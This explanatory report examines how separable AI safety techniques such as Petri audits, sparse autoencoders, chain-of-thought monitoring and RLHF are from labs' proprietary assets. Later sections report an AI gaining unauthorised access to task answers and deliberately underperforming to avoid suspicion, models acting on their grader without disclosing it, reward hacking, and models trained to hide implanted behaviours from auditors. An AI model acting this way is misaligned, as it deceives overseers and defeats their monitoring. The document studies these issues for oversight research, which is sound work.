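# Criteria for judging how separable an AI safety technique is from proprietary capability

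## Background: what a lab keeps to itself and what separability means

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies also develop safety techniques, which are methods that make a model less likely to cause harm or that detect when it might. Outsiders can use some of these techniques as soon as they are published. Others depend so heavily on the lab's own models and data that a published description is of little use to outsiders, and sharing some techniques would also improve a competitor's product. Separability is the degree to which outsiders can use a technique without anything else the lab owns, and the lab can share it without giving competitors a commercial benefit.

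Petri is near the separable end of the range. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released it in October 2025 as an open-source set of tests for any large language model, and later passed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. In a Petri test, an auditor model invents a scenario and converses with the target model, and a judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery. The user can reach all three models through the paid online interfaces (APIs) that labs offer to any customer. In the worked example in Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, one of Anthropic's models audits one of OpenAI's, and the user supplies only access keys and money. A full run through more than 170 built-in scenarios typically takes a few hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has made Petri a major part of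 how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

Deliberative alignment, by contrast, is hard to separate from proprietary capability. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models the text of its safety policies. These are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI first trained such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model a set of risky requests, each preceded by the relevant policy text, and used a second model with access to the policies to filter the responses. It deleted the policy text from the remaining examples before training on them, so that they showed a model recalling the policy without a reminder. Reinforcement learning followed, with the second model supplying the reward. The description is public, but running the procedure as OpenAI did requires a strong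 reasoning model whose weights one can change, OpenAI's internal policies and its scoring model, all of which were held inside OpenAI.

### Making a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that more than 100 independent experts helped write, estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers first collect text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful content, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network. A pretraining run lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward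 to use.

Post-training shapes how the base model behaves. The developer may train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or may reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and issue the reward. Nobody can write such a program for most other requests, so labs ask people which answers they prefer and train a reward model on those choices. The reward model then scores new answers in place of people. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* calls this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the traditional way to get a language model to follow instructions.

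The lab then serves the model by adding filters and an interface, running the system on large clusters of computers, and selling access. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

### What labs treat as secret

For a lab that sells access to a model, the weights are the product, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic's system card (the document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists controls against weight theft among the company's protections. The card is more than 300 pages long, but its section on training covers post-training in one sentence. That section describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

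Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists facts about a training run that a company might regard as commercially sensitive. Start and end dates hint at a release date, which competitors could try to beat. The amount of computation indicates costs and the model's likely capability, and the location of a computing cluster also reveals something about costs. A good dataset is an advantage if rivals do not know it exists. Belfield also reports an allegation that companies stay silent about their data because openness would expose scraped copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits.

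Companies' conduct fits this account. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found them most opaque about training data, training computation and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop comes from new indicators and low-scoring newcomers such as xAI, so the changes at individual companies are a better guide. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, published its training computation in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

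Labs protect recipes and infrastructure differently. Anthropic uses classifiers on Fable 5 to block requests for help building pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems or AI chips, because it says it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack matching safeguards. It also uses classifiers to look for distillation, in which someone trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models using as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. A lab that serves its model to the public therefore leaks some capability even if it keeps the weights private.

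### Separability and the four layers of a technique

A technique is more separable the more fully others can use it without the lab's private assets, and the less capability they gain from receiving it. Even Petri can depend on private assets. Its add-on, Dish, makes tests more realistic by using a model's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the real software around it, and outsiders often have neither.

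A lab can share or withhold a technique in layers: the idea, the recipe (the settings and steps that make the idea work), the artefacts the lab built along the way (code, data and trained weights), and the evidence that the technique does what its developers claim. Asking whether the technique as a whole is separable therefore tends to produce a muddled answer.

Inoculation prompting is a simple example. Suppose the training data will teach a model a bad habit, such as writing code that cheats its tests by hard-coding the expected results. The idea is to request the habit openly in the training prompts, so that the model is less likely to learn it as its default behaviour. The recipe is also short, as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) show in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added such a request to every training prompt and left it out when they tested the model afterwards. To choose the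 wording, they suggest trying candidates on the model before training and using the one that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour. Their paper and code are public, so an outsider with a model to fine-tune can get the first three layers in an afternoon.

Outsiders can check only some of the evidence for inoculation prompting. Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings, all using supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. In some cases the treated models complied more readily with harmful requests, and in some cases longer training weakened the benefit. A later study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), looked at models that learn to exploit flaws in how their work is graded and then misbehave more widely. With inoculation prompts, such models scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. That result is encouraging, and outsiders can try to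 replicate it. But only a lab can find out how the method behaves in the training run of a commercial frontier model, and if the lab publishes a graph from that run, others can't check it.

The gap between layers is much wider for RLHF, although the idea has been public for years. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write that an outsider checking a claim that RLHF had cut a model's toxic outputs by 80 per cent would need the training configuration, the reward model, the evaluation pipeline and the model before RLHF. They judge that labs almost never release the reward model or the evaluation pipeline.

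A lab can also give a chosen reader access to the evidence layer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one part of the company's August 2026 report for METR, an independent evaluator. They worked only from the internal version of that report, so they saw Anthropic's account of its evidence but did not examine the underlying evidence separately. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, which let the lab decide how much of it the public would see. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

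### Four relations that people run together

When a lab calls a technique proprietary, it could mean any of four things.

A technique may be hard to separate from proprietary capability because it needs private assets. Dependence is how much worse a technique works when outsiders replace the lab's weights, data, scale or infrastructure with what they can get. For example, a lab might fit a simple statistical detector to its own model's internal activity to flag deceptive answers. The method is a standard textbook one, so describing it reveals nothing proprietary, and using it doesn't change the model's answers. But the detector is useless to anyone outside the lab, including rivals, because it is fitted to the lab's own network.

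Exposure is what a description of a technique reveals about the lab's other secrets. Suppose a lab publishes a keyword filter that removes weapons instructions from training text. Anyone can run it, competitors already have better ones, and it doesn't improve the lab's product. But the examples in the appendix come from the lab's training corpus, and a publisher recognises passages from its books. The lab now faces the kind of lawsuit that Belfield mentions, even though its competitors have gained nothing.

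A safety technique may also make the model more useful in general, an effect called product-quality spillover or, in some of the literature, a "capability externality". For example, a lab might use public data and a method that every competitor adopted the year before to train its model to ask before deleting a user's files. Customers like the change, but the lab used nothing private to make it, and rivals would learn nothing new from a paper describing it.

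Finally, rival advantage is what a competitor gains from using the shared technique, beyond what it already had or would soon have found. It can exist without any spillover. Suppose hospitals buy only models that have passed a certain kind of safety test, and a lab gives away a test kit that runs on any model and contains nothing derived from the lab's own model. A competitor that lacked such a kit can now use it and sell to hospitals, even though its model answers no better than before.

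Real techniques usually mix these, which is probably why people treat them as one problem, but the remedies differ. A lab can often edit exposure out of a paper. It can ease dependence by giving researchers access to a model or by releasing a substitute dataset. Spillover that competitors already benefit from is a poor reason for secrecy. A real advantage to rivals is harder to deal with, because redacting it would also remove the part that others wanted. The lab then has to decide whether the safety benefit is worth the commercial loss.

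### Why the judgement matters

Part of Anthropic's stated strategy depends on other companies being able to use what it publishes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he and others founded the company on a theory he calls a "Race to the Top". One part of the theory is that "technical safety innovations, once published, could be adopted by other companies". The other parts are that responsible practices attract talented staff, which presses competitors to match those practices, and that published risk analyses improve public oversight. As an example of this pressure on competitors, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices led them to choose it, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

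Pressure of that kind gives a competitor a motive to adopt a technique, but if a published method works only with Anthropic's reward models and data, a willing competitor still cannot use it. The adoption argument then fails for that method, however strong the incentives are. If a method is easy for others to use but also makes models more capable, publishing it speeds up the field. Amodei concedes a version of this when he writes that leading the field gives a company more influence over others and also accelerates everyone. The adoption argument is strongest for techniques that meet both halves of the definition of separability, and how many do is an empirical question.

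Governments and outside researchers also have a stake in whether a safety technique can be separated from proprietary capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies must sometimes limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, and notes that low transparency makes models harder to study. When a lab says it cannot share a safety method, outsiders need a way to tell whether the reason is sound or just convenient.

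### Six criteria and eight test cases

Six criteria follow from the relations above. Four cover dependence: on the frontier model's weights, on private data, on scale (the size of the model and the computation behind it) and on infrastructure (the systems for training and serving it). The other two are product-quality spillover and rival advantage. Exposure is more a property of the write-up than of the technique, so it works better as a check on each layer before release than as a seventh criterion.

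Eight techniques, some of them tools for inspecting a finished model and others ways of training one, can put the criteria to the test:

- Automated auditing tools such as Petri have one model probe another for bad behaviour; Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, note that frontier developers increasingly rely on them before release.
- Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret.
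- Chain-of-thought monitoring checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, usually with a second model.
- Constitutional classifiers are filters that block harmful requests and answers, and that learn what to block from examples generated out of a written set of rules.
- Deliberative alignment trains a reasoning model to recall and apply written safety policies before it answers.
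- Inoculation prompting requests a bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards the answers that people prefer.
- Process supervision rewards the individual steps of a model's reasoning, where ordinary training rewards only the final answer.

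## Earlier frameworks for deciding what safety work to share

Two of the six criteria, product-quality spillover and rival advantage, draw on earlier work. Since 2019, several groups of researchers have tried to decide which safety work competing companies or rival states can share without regretting it. Most worried about sharing too much and spent less time on whether the recipient could use what it received, so the four dependence criteria have few precedents.

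### Cooperation between companies

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked why AI companies might underinvest in safety even if all of them would prefer a careful industry. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which every company does better if all are careful, but each can move faster by being less careful. They defined cooperating as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defecting as failing to do so. The same reasoning applies to sharing a safety technique if publishing counts as cooperating and using others' methods while hiding one's own counts as defecting.

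In their model, two companies each make one choice. Call a company's payoff *a* when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates and the other defects, *c* when it defects and the other cooperates, and *d* when both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Askell and her co-authors draw five factors from this inequality. High trust means a high *p*. Shared upside means a high *a*, and shared downside means a low *d*. Low exposure means that a company loses little if it cooperates and the other doesn't, so *b* is not too bad. Low advantage means that a company gains little by exploiting the other's cooperation, so *c* is modest.

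A hypothetical example shows why the last two matter so much. If *a* is 6, *b* is 1, *c* is 5 and *d* is 3, cooperation is the better choice only when the company is more than two-thirds confident that the other will reciprocate. If *b* rises to 2.5, so that unreturned cooperation does less harm, the company needs to be only a little over one-third confident. But if *b* stays at 1 and *c* rises to 7, cooperation is never the better choice, however confident the company is, because exploiting a cooperative partner now yields more than cooperating with it. Real companies interact repeatedly, which helps because each has a reason to build trust early and avoid retaliation later.

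"Exposure" here means a company's loss when nobody reciprocates, not what a published description reveals about its other secrets. For a shared safety technique, both low exposure and low advantage depend heavily on rival advantage. A competitor that takes the method and gives nothing back gets *c*, and the lab that published it gets *b*. If the method does little for competitors, both their temptation to do this and the publishing lab's loss are small.

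Askell and colleagues recommended joint work on shared research problems, such as common benchmarks and datasets for safety research. But they warned that companies did little active joint research, partly because a company may struggle to separate its research (the ideas, findings, data and code) from its product plans and private technical systems. These four parts of research roughly match the layers of a technique, which are the idea, the evidence and two kinds of artefact. Askell and colleagues thought a developer could reasonably hesitate to release code closely tied to its own infrastructure, and should certainly hesitate to release private data. They offered no way to measure how entangled research is with private systems and plans, but they suggested increasing openness in small steps, so that neither side gains much by defecting at any step. A lab could do this layer by layer, releasing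 an idea first and the recipe once others have released something too.

### Four risks of cooperation between rival states

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses this case, among others, to argue that the risk of cooperation depends on what exactly the parties cooperate on.

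An earlier framework for unofficial US–China talks, by Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, had named two dangers. One was "proliferation", the spread of information about how to build systems with more offensive or dual-use capability, and the other was "unintended capabilities disclosure". Bucknall and colleagues work with four:

- Cooperation might advance the global frontier of AI capability, because some safety work also improves performance or makes a system easier to deploy.
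- It might help a rival more than it helps the leading state, either through the results or through knowledge and resources that the rival picks up along the way.
- It might expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. Modelling the threat of AI cyberattacks on national infrastructure, for example, may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It might let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in a jointly built system.

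They rated four areas of technical work against these risks.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Enables harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
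| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computation went into a training run. It scores well because it confirms a claim without changing the system. The parties can also agree in advance on what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries allowed surveillance flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre may still learn about its chips or security systems, and a partner could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues think open-source development and rewards for finding flaws would help with the second problem.

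Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They score best because they mostly record what every party already knows and can be written without access to anyone else's system. The main worry is that states and companies sometimes use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous model. Evaluations are riskier too, because thorough testing involves trying to get a model's best performance, and the methods for doing so are useful outside testing. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the phrase in their system prompts. A good measure of a dangerous capability also gives anyone who wants that capability a target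 to train towards.

No area scored above moderate on any risk, so the differences between areas are modest, and Bucknall and colleagues say that states should not avoid the two riskier areas. They left the benefits of cooperation in each area for future work. This omission matters most for protocols, since if an area is safe because it contains little that is new, sharing it may also achieve less than sharing a technique that other developers lack.

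*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) takes up the idea. It draws on comments from more than 100 participants in an April 2025 conference in Singapore, including staff of several frontier labs. It cites Bucknall and colleagues on "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would gain from sharing widely, and compares these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Its examples are risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, assessments of risk-management frameworks and some tests for dangerous capabilities. For those tests, it distinguishes between telling others that a model poses a global risk, which serves everyone, and sharing methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, which could be sensitive.

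### Ratings of what companies do

Companies have different things to lose than states do. An informal 2024 study compared frontier AI labs with firms in aviation, energy, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity, then rated nine safety practices by how much could go wrong if labs collaborated on them. It rated most of them low-risk, including risk assessment, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), outside audits and background checks on staff. It identified three as riskier: model evaluations, which could alert competitors to capabilities they hadn't noticed; alignment techniques, which are hard to separate from capability gains; and cybersecurity, which involves sensitive details.

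The comparison with cybersecurity firms is the most useful part. These firms tend to publish general good practice but share implementation details only in direct exchanges or closed groups.

The ratings themselves are less reliable, because the text and the summary table contradict each other. The text puts cybersecurity among the riskier practices and incident reporting among the safer ones. The table reverses them, rating incident reporting as high risk because a report might reveal a capability. Both ratings of incident reporting are defensible because they apply to different kinds of report. A competitor would learn very little from a bare notice that a model caused an outage, but could learn a lot from a full account of how an agent got past a company's defences.

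### Whether safety and performance are separate

All these judgements depend partly on whether safety research can advance without making models more capable. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) say that it can in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a workshop on ways to build trust between states, such as crisis hotlines and shared evaluations. OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley held the workshop. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues describe performance and safety as "two different research streams", and conclude that developers can coordinate on security while restricting research that improves performance. They say this is why commercial labs are often willing to open-source evaluations and tools for tracing the origin of content.

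To illustrate the difference, they contrast a model that can explain nuclear physics, which is a capability, with a model that refuses to give details of bomb-building, which is a safety measure. They also observe that performance can improve with little change in safety. That is true, but it doesn't establish that safety can improve with little change in performance, which is what labs deciding what to share need. Even their own footnotes don't keep the two separate, since the works they list as interpretability and alignment research include a paper on a prompting method that helps language models with complex reasoning.

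Thurnherr (2025) takes a more cautious view in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. She is advising the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, on what to share with their counterparts abroad. She argues that research that makes a system safer also makes it more reliable, so the distinction between safety and capabilities research is "conceptually challenging". For example, a model that follows instructions more faithfully is both safer and a better product.

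Her proposal avoids the difficulty by asking two narrower questions about any item that would be useful to share: whether it could contain sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance capabilities or increase national security risks. If the answer to both is clearly no, she calls the item a "No Brainer", to be shared by default. This tier includes evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident and software for running tests. Doubtful items, such as early safety research and detailed evaluation methods, are in a "Gray Area" and are decided case by case. A "High Trust" tier covers material such as model weights, proprietary datasets and pre-release test results, which an institute might share only with particular allies.

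Thurnherr's general argument is stronger, because plenty of work belongs to both streams. But Shoker and colleagues are partly right, since a tool that records where an image came from probably does nothing for a language model's reasoning. Their other example, evaluations, is mixed. Under Thurnherr's scheme, a platform for running tests is a "No Brainer", but the detailed methods for drawing out dangerous behaviour are not. How much a technique improves a product has to be measured case by case.

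### How well the frameworks fit single techniques

The ratings cover broad areas, and risk can vary more within an area than between areas. Bucknall and colleagues rate infrastructure as a moderate risk for exposing sensitive information, but say that high-level testing platforms such as Inspect, which the UK institute built, probably carry no such risk. They make a similar exception for evaluations, since testing whether a model produces biased content requires far less sensitive knowledge than testing whether it can attack a computer network. Thurnherr says that her own categories are too general and that later work should split them.

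Five of the eight test cases, sparse autoencoders and the four training methods, have no category in Bucknall and colleagues' table. Automated auditing tools fit under evaluations or infrastructure. Chain-of-thought monitoring and constitutional classifiers fit roughly under infrastructure, where the paper also discusses monitoring systems. Omitting training methods is a serious gap because they are the kind of work most likely to help a rival. The paper's own introduction gives RLHF as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

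The ratings also rest on expert judgement, and some of the experts worked on more than one of these sources. Brundage helped write the 2019 paper and the workshop paper. Trager helped write the workshop paper and the paper on rival states, which Thurnherr co-authored. Bengio and Mindermann worked on the rival-states paper and the Singapore document. When these sources agree that standards are safe to share, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never worked together.

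A simple way to check whether people apply criteria consistently would be to have several of them rate the same items separately and compare the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) did this for a related rubric, which scores how well safety papers support their claims. On eight alignment papers, agreement between raters reached 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that people can apply a rubric of this kind consistently. Navaie also proposes a four-level ladder for disclosure when commercial secrecy or dangerous information limits openness. The ladder grades how much researchers reveal about the evidence for a claim, so it applies to only one layer of a technique.

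A different problem is that these frameworks focus on states, so the risk of helping a rival has to be judged again when the rival is a company. Suppose OpenAI gave Anthropic a training method that made its models much more pleasant to use. An American official worried about China might see no loss, since both companies are American, but OpenAI might see a large one. Conversely, a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might have no commercial value and still be too sensitive to show a foreign government.

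### Which of the six criteria they cover

The three most developed frameworks cover the criteria as follows. "In passing" means the issue is mentioned but not used to judge what to share.

| Criterion | Askell and colleagues | Bucknall and colleagues | Thurnherr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on weights | No | No | No |
| Dependence on private data | In passing | No | No |
| Dependence on scale | No | In passing | No |
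| Dependence on infrastructure | In passing | In passing | No |
| Product-quality spillover | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rival advantage | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries for spillover need careful reading. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint work advances the most capable systems in the world, and Thurnherr asks whether a leak would help someone build better systems. A technique could make a chatbot noticeably nicer to use without doing either. The 2024 study of company practices also covers spillover and rival advantage, while the workshop's claim about separate research streams concerns only spillover.

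Earlier frameworks only briefly address whether safety work depends on proprietary capability. Askell and colleagues' warning about entangled code and data explains why a lab may be reluctant to release them, and implies that outsiders might struggle to run the code. Bucknall and colleagues note that some safety research needs a great deal of computation because the models are so large, and suggest that states could build a shared cluster for it. Song and colleagues list the amount of model access each kind of evaluation requires as an unsolved problem. Thurnherr mentions weights and proprietary datasets as secrets to protect, but doesn't ask whether a method would work without them.

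That question matters, for example, when a lab fits a deception detector to its own model. A description of the detector would pass both of Thurnherr's tests and go to every institute in the network, but none of them could use the detector without access to the model's internals.

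## Dependence on the frontier model's weights and internal states

The deception detector needs access to a model's internals, but some techniques need only a conversation with the model. A simple way to judge how much a technique depends on the weights is to find the least access it needs to work.

### A ladder of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access adds a full view and the ability to fine-tune the model. These levels are too broad for judging individual techniques, so the table below divides them into seven narrower ones.

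| Access | What it provides | Work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Prompts and answers | Auditing with Petri |
| Raw chain of thought | The model's unedited reasoning | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
| Output probabilities | The probability the model gave each possible next word | Measuring a capability with less random variation |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of the model | Inoculation prompting |
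| Internal activations | The numbers that pass between the model's layers | Training a sparse autoencoder |
| Full weights | The whole network, to copy, alter or differentiate | Tuning a sparse autoencoder against the model's own predictions |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the model saved during training | Finding out when a bad tendency appeared |

The table's order is approximate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative, but puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category with training data and source code. Fine-tuning is fairly low in the table because a lab can offer it through an API without revealing anything inside the network. Checkpoints are at the top because a developer that publishes a finished model's weights usually doesn't release the earlier copies.

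Deeper access to a model doesn't always expose more of the lab's proprietary information. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could use even output probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. A lab can grant deeper access without handing over the weights by letting evaluators run some tools on activations through a controlled interface. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, grey- and white-box access for outsiders is still very limited.

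Outsiders can test a technique's dependence by running it on an open-weight model, where they have every level of access except the last, and measuring what they lose. This involves two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Removing access while keeping the same model measures how much the technique needs that access, while changing the model at the same level of access measures how well the open model substitutes for the lab's.

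Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of sabotage attempts when it reads the activations of a lab's own model, 75 per cent when it reads only that model's text, and 50 per cent when it reads the activations of an open-weight model. Switching to the open-weight model lowers the detection rate by 30 percentage points, compared with 5 for losing access to the activations. Outsiders would then gain more from ordinary access to the lab's model than from full access to the open-weight one.

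### Automated auditing tools

Petri needs only the lowest level of access. The user supplies a short "seed" instruction that describes what to investigate, and an auditor model sends messages to the target. The auditor can also write the target's system prompt, make up tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. When Anthropic first released Petri, it tested 14 frontier models on 111 seeds, entirely through a public API. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results with one auditor from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and with judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

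An audit that needs only text might miss things that deeper access would reveal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* by keeping the model fixed and varying the tools. They trained copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

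With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many fragments of text for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the output may include information that would be left out of an assistant's replies. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models but never matched the best text-based tools. Adjusting the activations to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the models' answers often described faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

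These results suggest that auditing loses little without access to internals, but an outsider auditing a closed model may be unable to use the most successful tool. That tool needs raw text completion, and companies that sell access to a chat model usually put every request into a chat format. In an earlier experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors with black-box access failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. That is a harder case, since a model that hides an ability can give the same answers as one that lacks it.

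The third qualification is that a tool can be easy to share without being very effective. When the investigator could read summaries of Petri transcripts, its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9 per cent. Petri's default seeds covered a fairly narrow set of scenarios, and the investigator relied on them too much. The summaries did help it find some behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, which it identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone.

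Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to measure how much private material improves a text-only audit. In audits for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, the share of realism comparisons that the audits won rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of hacking didn't change significantly.

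### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Sparse autoencoders need activations. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers try to describe each vector as a combination of a few more meaningful parts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain how they did this for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. The autoencoder takes a vector *x* of length *n* and computes

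*f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

where *W*₁ and *b*₁ are learned numbers and σ sets small values to zero. The result *f* is much longer than *x*, but almost all its entries are zero. A second step tries to rebuild the original vector:

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training minimises the error in the rebuilt vector plus a penalty for each non-zero entry:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in *f*)

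A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer entries. Each entry corresponds to one column of *W*₂, a direction in the space of possible vectors. Researchers work out what an entry represents by looking at the text that activates it. For example, one entry in the Gemma models responds to online scams and fraudulent emails.

Because these directions belong to one layer of one model, researchers train a separate autoencoder for each layer of each model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a set of autoencoders for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. Two of these models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, use vectors of the same length, but each has its own autoencoders for every layer. Researchers can save some of this work when models are closely related. McDougall and colleagues made the autoencoders for Gemma's chat models by further training the base models' autoencoders on conversations.

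Circuit tracing goes further by trying to show how one part of a computation leads to another. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the vector that leaves a processing block from the one that enters it. Like sparse autoencoders, they use only a few active entries. The model's attention patterns determine how much it draws on each earlier word. If a researcher holds these patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder entries become linear. The researcher can then calculate how much one entry contributes to another and follow the chain towards the answer.

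A cross-layer transcoder covers all of a model's layers together, and its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained these only for the two smallest Gemma models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Even so, Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the whole project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, for models with at most 27 billion parameters.

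Outsiders can do everything the method requires on an open-weight model if they can pay for it, but they can't start on a closed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research.

How much this matters for safety depends on what the autoencoders reveal. In *AuditBench*, they gave little benefit overall but made a large difference in one case. Some models had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the investigator found in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs with two text-based tools.

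Unlike other outsiders, rival labs have full access to frontier models of their own. A published recipe for sparse autoencoders is as useful to a competitor as to the lab that invented it, but a university or government can't apply it to either company's closed models. A technique that depends on weights can therefore be available to rivals but not to the people who would use it for oversight.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

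Chain-of-thought monitoring is useful because a model's written reasoning can reveal what its answer hides. In a case Anthropic documented, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who saw only the submission would have had little reason to suspect what had happened.

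A monitor needs the raw reasoning but no weights, activations or training. Anyone can monitor an open-weight reasoning model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For closed models, labs often provide only a summary of the reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from customers and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Raw reasoning is useful for distillation because it shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Providing only a summary protects the lab from this use of the raw reasoning, but the summary may leave out the sentence a monitor needs.

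Outsiders therefore depend on the lab's permission more than on its technology. A lab can show the raw text to chosen evaluators without giving them any part of the model. Charnock and colleagues report that some recent evaluators have had this access, and that it helps evaluators tell whether a model refused a task, underperformed or lacked the ability.

A monitor that reads a model's raw text can still miss misbehaviour the model never writes about. Two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from tests designed to reveal this tendency. They took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least some of those actions came without any written mention of it. Anthropic has reported a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that read the model's activations found signs of awareness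 of grading in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Catching such cases requires a higher level of access to the model than ordinary chain-of-thought monitoring does.

### Using a technique and showing that it works

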